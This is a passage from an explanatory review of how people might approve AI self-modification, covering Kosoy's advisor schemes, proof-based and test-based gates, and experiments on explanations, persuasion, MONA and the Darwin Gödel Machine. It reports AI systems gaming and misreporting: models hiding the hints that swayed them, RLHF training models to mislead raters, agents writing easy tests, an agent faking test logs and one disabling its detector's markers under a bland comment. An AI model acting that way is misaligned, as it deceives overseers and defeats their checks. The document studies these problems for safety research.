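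An annotation in this scheme explains what a question means, whereas in the 2018 proposal it explained why a change was safe. For the planner, the formal question might ask for the expected difference in water supply over ten years with and without the change. The annotation "How much more water will the new planner deliver?" would be a bad translation because it omits the ten-year period, and the engineer should reject it. To help her spot such flaws, the AI would also write a critique of its own translation. To guard against dangerous questions, Kosoy relies on quantilization and assumes that finding a useful question takes much less searching than finding a malicious one.

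Kosoy wanted the scheme to work with users who refuse to answer, contradict themselves or change their minds. In her first version, later answers override earlier ones, and the AI asks for a committed answer only when it is about to do something irreversible. It tells the user what each possible answer would lead to. The user can still change a committed answer, and the AI then recovers as well as it can.

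A later version treats the user at each moment as a separate player in a game, with her own beliefs and values. Suppose the engineer accepts the skipped inspections on Monday and objects to them on Friday. She may have learned more about what she wanted all along, or her values may have changed. The AI has an incentive to encourage such learning and to avoid changing her values. It decides whether to wait before an irreversible step by using her present beliefs about how reliable her later beliefs will be. If on Monday she expects to learn something important from a pressure test on Thursday, the AI should not install the planner on Tuesday.

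This works only if the AI can model the user's beliefs accurately. Kosoy worried about an AI that is strong enough to cause a catastrophe but too weak to know that it shouldn't. She therefore added a second requirement, a limit on dangerousness. Pick an event $S$, such as the arrival of a better AI. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}$ follow a safe default until $S$ and $\pi_{\text{learn}}$ follow the learning AI until $S$, with both then switching to the best policy by the user's beliefs. The dangerousness is

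$$D_S=\mathbb{E}\big[U\mid \pi_{\text{base}}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[U\mid \pi_{\text{learn}}\big]$$

Suppose a better AI arrives after two years of a ten-year period. The old planner delivers 0.90 a year until then, and the better AI achieves 0.99 afterwards. The new planner delivers 0.95 for two years but wears out the pipes, so that nobody can achieve more than 0.80 afterwards. The new planner looks better over the first two years, but over all ten the average is 0.972 with the old planner and 0.830 with the new one. The new planner's dangerousness is the difference, 0.142.

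Kosoy saw a conflict between this limit and debate. An AI can become confident about how the engineer will answer a question, but it can never be certain that no further rebuttal would change her mind. If the engineer's answer counts only after she has heard every good objection, the AI may never be able to guarantee that an action is safe.

### Byrnes's doubts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explained and criticised Kosoy's approach in an essay that includes her replies. His main example is a scheme she proposed in 2021, based on the principle that an AI should not make things worse, by the user's own beliefs, than if the user worked alone. The user regularly estimates her chances of success and failure. The AI might draw five samples of what the user could do in the next hour and follow the one it expects to leave her most optimistic. If the user's own risk of disaster in that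 hour is at most 1%, the AI's is at most 5%. The AI takes over only when the expected benefit outweighs the extra risk.

Byrnes suspects that proofs about an AI's outputs don't address the hard part. To predict where a new idea will lead, an AI has to come up with the idea first. He thinks coming up with it requires reinforcement learning on thoughts, which rewards the AI for useful edits to its own picture of the world. He expects such a system, by default, to work out that seizing control of its off-switch would help it.

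His argument is a serious problem for approval in general. Edits of this kind are self-modifications because they change the AI's beliefs, and they would happen far too often for an advisor to read an annotation for each. The advisor could approve the installation of a new planner but not the thinking that produced it.

Kosoy agreed that an AI would need to learn in this way, and said that her work on agents that run programs internally was meant to formalise such learning. She also compared her method to cryptography, where a proof covers every possible attack without listing them, as long as its assumptions hold. The comparison describes the method fairly, but cryptographers have spent decades trying to break their assumptions, and nobody has tested assumptions about human advisors nearly as hard.

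### What became of the 2018 proposal

By 2023, Kosoy preferred Physicalist Superimitation, a scheme in which no advisor approves changes. The AI infers the user's goals only from the period before it began to influence the user, which removes any incentive to manipulate the user. It then pursues those goals more effectively than the user could. Kosoy said she was relatively pessimistic about approaches that rely on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, though she thought weak forms of it might be feasible.

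Her later model of self-improvement, in which an agent learns from programs that it runs internally, assumes that running most programs has no irreversible side effects. This assumption is reasonable for testing a planner inside a computer, but installing one in a water system could have irreversible effects.

The later work that Kosoy lists is mostly learning theory, such as regret bounds for agents whose models leave some questions open, and it does not cover approved self-modification. She seems to have dropped the 2018 proposal without refuting it, although she kept the annotation for a while in Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, for a different purpose.

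One of her ideas from the dialogic period suggests another kind of approval, in which an AI would attach a formal certificate to each action, showing that the action is not dangerous. People would then have to trust only the simple program that checks certificates, and could ignore how the AI came up with the action or its certificate.

### A rewrite that comes with a proof

One part of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine acts in the world. Another searches for proofs in a formal system whose axioms describe the machine's hardware, its software, its environment and its utility function. The machine installs a rewrite only after proving that

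$$\mathbb{E}\big[U\mid \text{switch now}\big]>\mathbb{E}\big[U\mid \text{keep the present program}\big]$$

The present program would keep searching for rewrites, so the right-hand side already includes any better one it might find later. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine installs is globally optimal in this sense, provided the formal system is consistent and its axioms are true.

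For the pump controller, the axioms would have to describe the pipes. If they include the link between skipped inspections and bursts, and the harm from bursts outweighs the benefit of faster planning, the machine cannot prove that the new planner is better and will keep the old one. If the axioms omit that link, the machine may find a valid proof and install the new planner. A program can check a billion lines of proof, but the engineer still has to judge whether the axioms describe her city. She would need an accurate natural-language account of them, which brings back the translation problem in Kosoy's dialogues.

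Demanding proof also rules out many good changes. The Gödel machine rejects any change it cannot prove is an improvement, no matter how well the change does in tests. For a neural network with billions of weights, there may be no proof short enough to find.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Proof runs into a further difficulty when the new version will also act on proofs. Suppose an AI reasons in a formal system $T$ and wants to build a successor that takes an action only if $T$ proves the action safe. To approve the successor in general, without knowing which actions will come up, the AI needs the principle that whatever $T$ proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this. Writing $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$", the theorem states

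$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P\rightarrow P),\ \text{then } T \text{ proves } P$$

So $T$ can prove that any proof it has of a statement $P$ would be correct only if it can already prove $P$. Take $P$ to be "0 = 1". If $T$ proved that any proof it has of "0 = 1" would be correct, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove "0 = 1", making it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that its own proofs are always correct.

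The AI can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound, but each generation then has to be weaker than the last. If the AI starts with a sequence of a hundred systems, each able to prove the next one sound, it can approve 99 successors, and the last of them cannot approve another.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A tiling agent approves successors very similar to itself, with similar goals, and these do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found technical ways around the obstacle but said that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. Their method extends to deterministic environments that the agent partly knows. A water system would also need the extension to probabilities and expected utility, which they called "very crude".

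Christiano argued in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that the obstacle matters less than it seems. People trust their own reasoning much as they trust a wise colleague, as far as experience has shown it to be reliable and not because of an axiom. They can overrule it when new evidence comes in. An AI that shared human values and reasoned as well as people do could estimate the value of building a successor the same way it estimates the value of anything else. Christiano concluded that researchers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or could safely leave it to such an AI.

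He also questioned whether an AI would have to get through billions of risky changes. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, by which point most earlier design work is obsolete. Batching small changes until they add up to 30% would slow progress by less than a quarter. At a risk of 1% per change, ten changes leave a 90% chance of avoiding lasting harm. But the risk of a batch of many small changes may well exceed 1%. Christiano answers that the failures of related changes are highly correlated, so the risk doesn't simply multiply.

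He worries most about bugs that lead the new system to hide them. He thinks these are much rarer than ordinary bugs, because they have to change the program's goals while leaving it working almost as intended. Earlier versions could also watch their successors at work. But the fast pump planner suggests that a flaw can last even when the system hides nothing and keeps its goals.

Christiano's argument assumes that the AI already shares human values, which is what an advisor most needs to establish. One reader also objected that a system specialised in mathematics and programming might redesign itself before it could reason at a human level about anything else. Benja Fallenstein still came much closer to Christiano's view in *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*. Fallenstein considered starting with an AI that matches people at mathematical philosophy, letting it improve itself a few dozen times,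 and then having it invent and approve a framework reliable enough for much faster self-improvement. Human approval would matter most for the early changes, because the AI they produce would approve the rest.

### Tests in place of proofs

If a proof is out of reach, an AI can offer statistical evidence. The new planner disagreed with the old one on 60 of 10,000 past problems, a rate of 0.6%. If those problems are a random sample of the ones the city will face, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far the true rate can exceed the measured one. With $n$ test problems, $M$ candidate planners to choose from, and a permitted chance $\delta$ of being wrong, the margin is

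$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For one planner and a 1% chance of error, the margin is 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate is at most about 2.1%. If the AI picked the planner from a million candidates by testing them on the same problems, the margin doubles to 3 points. If it could have written any of the $10^{301}$ or so programs that take 1,000 bits to describe, the margin is about 19 points, so the same test results give a weaker guarantee when an AI has more freedom to rewrite itself.

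If there is no limit on what the AI can become, no finite number of tests is enough. To set such a limit, *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* proposes accepting a change only if it improves results on test problems and keeps the AI's capacity, roughly the range of patterns it can fit, below a threshold that depends on the amount of data. In the paper's simulations, this rule preserved the ability to learn, while changes made for utility alone destroyed it.

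Both gates are simple enough for an advisor to check without understanding how the planner works. But they control average performance, and traps are often rare. Even if the new planner ran for 10,000 independent test days without a disaster, the engineer could be 95% sure only that the daily risk is below about 0.03%. A planner at that limit would cause a disaster roughly once every nine years.

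### An earlier version as the advisor

Modern AI systems change mostly through training, which can involve millions of small updates, far more than people can review. Under a 2026 proposal on the LessWrong forum, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning would read each of the model's attempts at a task and decide whether the model should learn from it.

In the post's example, a delivery robot earns more reward after it discovers a short cut along the pavement, where it runs over pedestrians. The frozen copy would reject that attempt, so the robot would never learn from it. The copy's values cannot drift, because its weights don't change. Copies saved later in training could also judge, and the developers would know that something had shifted if an early copy and a later one disagreed.

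The early copy may lack concepts that the new model has learned. It might approve a delivery in which the robot hits a box, even though the newer model has learned that there is a person inside. The post suggests training the early copy to predict what happens in the same environment, so that it learns the concept without being rewarded for the behaviour. Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three copies each miss a tenth of the harmful attempts independently, only one in a thousand gets past all three, but if they share a blind spot, one in ten still does.

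In the discussion, one commenter pointed out that the scheme amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with an infinite penalty whenever the judge objects, so the model learns to produce whatever looks good to the judge. Another thought that a delivery robot would be unlikely to learn to fool its judge, but that a language model would be far better at it. This is the annotation problem again, with a model in place of the engineer. A judge that can choose what the model learns can also steer training towards its own goals, so the scheme depends on the first copy being trustworthy.

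The proposal remains untested. The post contains no experimental results, and one reader replied that they would like to see someone try something like it. The post does suggest a small first experiment. A judge would predict which personality traits a set of attempts would reinforce, and researchers would then train a model on those attempts to check the prediction.

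## Experiments: whether explanations are accurate and help the person who approves

Kosoy's 2018 proposal needs an AI that explains a change honestly and an advisor who decides better after reading the explanation. Researchers have studied both on other tasks, but none of the studies described here tests the proposal itself.

In most of these experiments, people or language models judged exam answers, short programs or claims about public issues, and the researchers already knew the right answers. An advisor who rules on a change to an AI has no answer key, and the change may consist of weights that nobody can read. But the advisor could also run tests and spend days on a decision, while some of these experiments allowed only a few minutes. The AI systems in the experiments chose their own words, often after being trained or told to be convincing, and none of them sampled its explanation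 from the texts that the reader might have written. The results therefore show what an advisor could expect without Kosoy's sampling rule, but not how well the rule would work.

### Hints that change an answer

Many recent language models, called reasoning models, write out their working as a chain of thought before they answer. Researchers test whether this working is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

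Chen and colleagues ran this test with six kinds of hint in their 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

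Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not reliably do better. In a second method, Young searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

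| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4's judgement | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

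The two methods' results differ most in the cases involving the professor's opinion. A keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on that opinion. A model can mention the opinion and still present its answer as if it had worked it out independently.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's test, nearly twice the rate in the 2025 study. This is weak evidence of progress, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

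Young also searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately. On average, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93% of its chains of thought and never in its answers. Young concludes that the models suppress the information, but the prompt asked for exactly one answer, so some of them may just have been brief. Either way, an annotation is more like a final answer than a chain of thought, so an advisor who could also read the chain of thought would learn more. This is a reason to require something like Kosoy's diary as well.

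### Similar reasons for opposite answers

Models also give unfaithful explanations when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where a model gives contradictory questions the same answer and justifies it with a different argument each time. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is pump A older than pump B?" and "Is pump B older than pump A?" A person who read only one of the arguments could find it reasonable. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but still not entirely faithful.

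A model's reasoning can also stay nearly the same when its answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) studied models whose knowledge conflicted with other information, and compared cases where the same model gave opposite answers to the same question. Even after statements about what the answer rested on were removed, the two chains of thought were 96% as similar as pairs that led to the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed by a statistically significant amount when its answer did. If a model would write nearly the same analysis whether it recommended a new planner or rejected it, most of that analysis cannot help an advisor choose.

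A chain of thought that isn't fully faithful can still be useful, because it may reveal many problems. Its usefulness may depend on the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into chains of thought to test whether the errors affect what the model writes next, and finds that the effect depends on the task's difficulty.

Researchers have also tried to train models to explain themselves better. In the study by Chen and colleagues, rewarding models for good results improved faithfulness only modestly, and the gains soon levelled off. Young cites work by Wang and colleagues in which training for consistent reasoning narrowed the gap between what models did and the reasons they gave.

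*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes a more direct method, which changes the factors that a model named as decisive and checks whether its answer changes as its explanation implies. Developers could then reward the model for passing the check. Suppose the pump controller writes that it proposed the new planner because demand changes suddenly. Engineers could give it records in which demand is steady. If it proposes the same planner anyway, sudden changes were not the deciding reason. An advisor could use this check without access to the controller's weights. But the check tests only the reasons the controller gives, so it could miss a danger the controller left out.

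### One explanation or two opposing ones

An explanation could be accurate and still not help the advisor, and it could do harm if it is misleading. Experiments on debate often compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. A person judges which answer is right, usually after questioning the AI. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the judges also answered before hearing any argument, which shows how well they did without help.

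In the five experiments by Carro and colleagues, 507 people judged claims about little-known science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft policy. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. An earlier trial, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), asked people to judge claims about COVID-19.

| Study | What the judges received | Correct before | Correct after |
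|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | One-sided argument | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One-sided argument | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a question on a related topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

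In both studies, people did better after a debate but no better after a one-sided argument. In the newer study, though, the debate judges started well below 50%, the score expected from guessing, and ended less than eight points above it. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related topics, but not by a statistically significant amount. An engineer who learned from a debate that one planner skips inspections might miss a similar flaw in the next planner.

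One-sided arguments did the most harm to people who had started out right. In the COVID-19 trial, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the AI disagreed with them. An engineer who distrusts a new planner for good reasons could similarly be talked into approving it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that in earlier consultancies with human experts, many of the judges' mistakes came from experts who obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result.

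These results would exaggerate the danger if an AI's proposals were usually good. If 95% of them were safe, an advisor who believed everything would be right 95% of the time. But that advisor would also approve every trap, and the advisor is there to catch traps.

The results are less encouraging for schemes in which a weaker AI approves changes to a stronger one. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance might explain the fall. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. When similar AI judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. An approval panel of several copies of one model could therefore be less reliable than it looks.

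### Training an AI to win approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and train the first to get high predicted ratings. If people approve wrong answers that sound right, this training rewards the first model for producing them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes each to decide which answer was right, with access to the story. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

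Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved the answers. The share of wrong answers about stories that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. If each verdict on a program were independent, the chance of people accepting at least one of three wrong programs would rise from about 65% to 86%.

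The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed them all. Similarly, if the water system's engineer always tests planners on the same few simple days of demand, training for her approval could produce a planner that works on those days and fails on others.

Later work has cast doubt on how much of this effect comes from ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward model was never given the story, and that the model answering the questions was given only its opening. In about 86–88% of cases, the opening did not contain enough information to settle the question. Unable to learn to answer correctly, the model learned to give answers that sounded correct. Wen's team told the critics that they had limited the information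 deliberately, because human evaluators also work with limited information, but their paper does not mention this.

Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three settings with a newer model, the full stories and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer raised its reward by getting worse at the task. They did not repeat the part with human judges or rerun the programming task, where the original training had also cut off about a third of the prompts. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the original study greatly overstates how often this happens.

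The criticism seems right about ordinary training, but the flawed setup resembles the case that matters most for self-modification. A reward model without access to the story is much like an advisor who cannot understand a change to an AI's weights, because both can judge only how convincing the argument is. The study is therefore reasonable evidence of what happens when someone trains an AI on approvals from a judge who cannot check its claims.

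An AI can also learn to mislead without stating anything false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the number of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80% of all answers. In a marketplace test, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). The pump controller's annotation would be paltering if it left out the sentence on skipped inspections.

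### How persuasive an AI can be

An AI that wanted to mislead an advisor would have considerable skill at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters.

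The debaters did not improve significantly after eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity, and the AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the same charity.

The AI's main advantage was that it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. An advisor could therefore weaken an AI's persuasion by requiring short, slow annotations, though the AI would still argue about as well as a champion debater. A word limit would also give it an excuse to omit the skipped inspections.

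False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people hardly noticed them. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the other side had made things up. These listeners had no particular expertise. A water engineer would probably be better at spotting false claims about pumps, but she might be no better at spotting them in an explanation of an unfamiliar change to a neural network.

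Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This makes the effect somewhat less worrying in politics, where people can change their minds before they vote, but it doesn't help if an advisor has already approved an irreversible change.

### Training an AI to write answers that people can check

Developers could also train an AI to make its answers easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary. They trained a language model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

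The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier.

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples whose answers the researchers know.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
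3. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training examples, and the next round begins.

After several rounds, the verifier was harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately than in earlier rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and more of them were correct. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study may have been flawed. The game therefore also produces a model skilled at deceiving people, which developers would have to keep away from the advisor.

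Training a prover against a verifier works only if the verifier is the right size. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, while one with a ten-thousandth made the training unstable. One as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily. A method that uses a small model in place of a human advisor may therefore fail if the AI becomes far more capable than that model.

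The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid it by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form easier to check. The translated solutions looked easier to follow and accuracy did not drop, but a proper study with human readers is left for future work.

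This arrangement resembles Kosoy's, in which the AI can design a change by any method but must then explain it in terms the advisor understands. However, training the verifier requires many examples with known right answers. These exist for mathematics problems, but nobody has a large collection of self-modifications labelled safe or harmful in the long run. A solution can also be easy to check without reflecting how the AI found it, so the training promotes accuracy more than faithfulness.

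### Approval that looks ahead

An AI could also use one approved change to make the next one easier to approve. Suppose the pump controller proposes replacing its test problems with simpler ones on Monday, then proposes a new planner on Friday. The engineer sees nothing wrong with the new tests and approves them. The planner then passes them all, although it would have failed the old ones.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method that removes the incentive for such plans. Its senior author is Rohin Shah, who had earlier questioned Kosoy about delegation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximises

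$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

which includes all the rewards that later steps will bring. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces this with

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

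In the main test, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to solve small programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, each with an input and an expected output, and a second model scored whether the tests were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for each of its own tests that the program passed. Nobody scored how well the tests covered the problem. For example, if the task were to recognise prime numbers, the model could write ten correct tests that all used primes, and a program that always answered "yes" would pass them all.

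Suppose that thorough tests and easy tests both earn a reward of 0.8 for correctness, and that the model's program would pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Ordinary training without discounting adds the reward for passing tests to the reward for correctness. The total is 1.4 with thorough tests and 1.8 with easy ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the first step is trained only on the 0.8 for correctness, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easier.

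Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with ordinary training and ten with MONA, using the same scores for both. The ordinarily trained models wrote simple tests and earned high rewards, but their programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA models earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. Gemini was already too good at such problems to leave much room for improvement, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer at the start. They think this may have affected what it learned, so the result shows that MONA can work but not how often ordinary training would go wrong in practice.

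The overseer's estimates do not have to be very accurate. In a simple grid world where the agent could block a camera to collect extra reward, Farquhar and colleagues added a lot of random noise to the estimates. The agent could still do the task without blocking the camera, provided the researchers let it plan a suitable number of steps ahead.

But the estimates must not depend on actual results. In another test, the agent rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, and a fixed copy of the model then decided on the loans. When the researchers used the outcomes of those decisions as the overseer's approval, the agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. This is a problem for an advisor who wants evidence from trials of a new planner, because an AI that learns from approvals based on trial results again has a reason to influence the trials.

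MONA also lowers performance, since an agent trained this way will, almost by definition, earn less reward than one trained in the ordinary way. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Experts thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer trying to foresee its value would probably not have rewarded it. Kosoy's sampling rule would reject good changes for much the same reason. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

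The method doesn't stop the agent from winning undeserved approval for a single action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to control later rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval of its present action, for instance by convincing a human rater that the action will turn out well. They note that the agent could explain its action before the overseer scores it, but warn that this may make such manipulation more likely. The pump controller would therefore have no reason to simplify Monday's tests for the sake of Friday's planner, but it could still write a misleading annotation for the planner itself. Kosoy's sampling rule targets the annotation, so the two methods might work better together than alone, though a single harmful change that gets past both could still be irreversible.

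## Observation: AI-written changes to AI systems, with and without human approval

AI systems already change parts of themselves, and they write much of the code that companies use to build new ones. Research prototypes usually keep or discard a change based on an automatic test. At software companies, people still approve many of the changes, and they usually have a written description of the change. No system described below follows Kosoy's proposal in full, but several come close to following one half of it.

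### A program that rewrites its own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before each rewrite, which is impractical for a real AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system evolves coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, write and run code. An agent can rewrite the Python code around the model, including its tools and working method, but it cannot change the model's weights.

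1. The main program picks an agent from an archive, which at first holds a single simple one. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The agent reads the logs of its own past tests and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes that feature into its own code. The result is a new agent, and the old one stays in the archive.
4. The main program tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the strongest agents face 200 in all.
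5. A new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive. The program discards the rest.

The main run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its model and took about two weeks to complete 80 rounds. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software. The first agent solved 20.0% of them, and the best later agent solved 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

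The gains carried over to another benchmark and a newer model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot exercises, twice as many as the first agent, without having practised on them. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both agents, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

An engineer could have explained most of the changes. The first agent could only view and overwrite whole files, while later agents could view a few lines and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. Kosoy's sampling rule would probably have allowed such changes.

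Her demand that every change have merit might have done more harm. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, and the features behind its success appeared later in the same line. An advisor who insisted on immediate improvement would have refused both changes and ended the line. "Worth trying" is a good enough reason to accept a change in an isolated test environment, but it would be a poor reason to accept one in a system that runs a city's water supply.

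The archive also makes rollback routine. A change can leave an agent unable to edit code, and therefore unable to repair itself. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder. With the archive, a bad change wastes one round. Rollback works because the archive and the rule for choosing parents are not part of the code that the agents may edit.

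### A perfect score for removing the detector

Claude sometimes pretended to use a tool when its input grew very long. In one log, it wrote a command to run six tests and then a report that all six had passed, though it had run nothing. The invented report gave a suspiciously short running time of 0.001 seconds, which Claude said was expected because the tests only imitated the database program.

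Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by the company that helped build the system, adds that the agent later read such a faked log as a record of its own work and wrongly concluded that its changes had passed the tests. An annotation based on that log would have been false, even though the agent was not trying to deceive an advisor.

Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this fault. They had each agent's code write a special marker into the log whenever the model actually used a tool. If the marker appeared in text that the model wrote itself, the model was imitating tool use. An agent could score up to 2 points, the first for avoiding imitation and the second for using real tools every time.

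Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means, such as deleting invented tool use from the model's output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes because it had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the detector found nothing, even though the model still invented tool use.

The cheating agent left the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers" in its new code. The comment accurately describes the change but omits that the change disables the detector, so a busy reviewer could take the edit for tidying up.

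The agent may not have known that either. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from it because they found that agents cheated more often when they could see the code. But selecting agents by score can spread a cheat that no agent intended. If one change in a hundred happens to break the detector and earns a perfect score, the program will tend to choose the agent with that change as a parent, and its offspring will inherit the broken detector.

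The researchers caught the trick because the archive records every change and people read those records. They could discard the agent, so no lasting harm followed. But no person had approved the change beforehand. The safeguards were an isolated environment, time limits, restricted web access and reading the code changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future system might include a part that it cannot modify and that can halt the rest, but they did not build one.

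### Safety that the score did not measure

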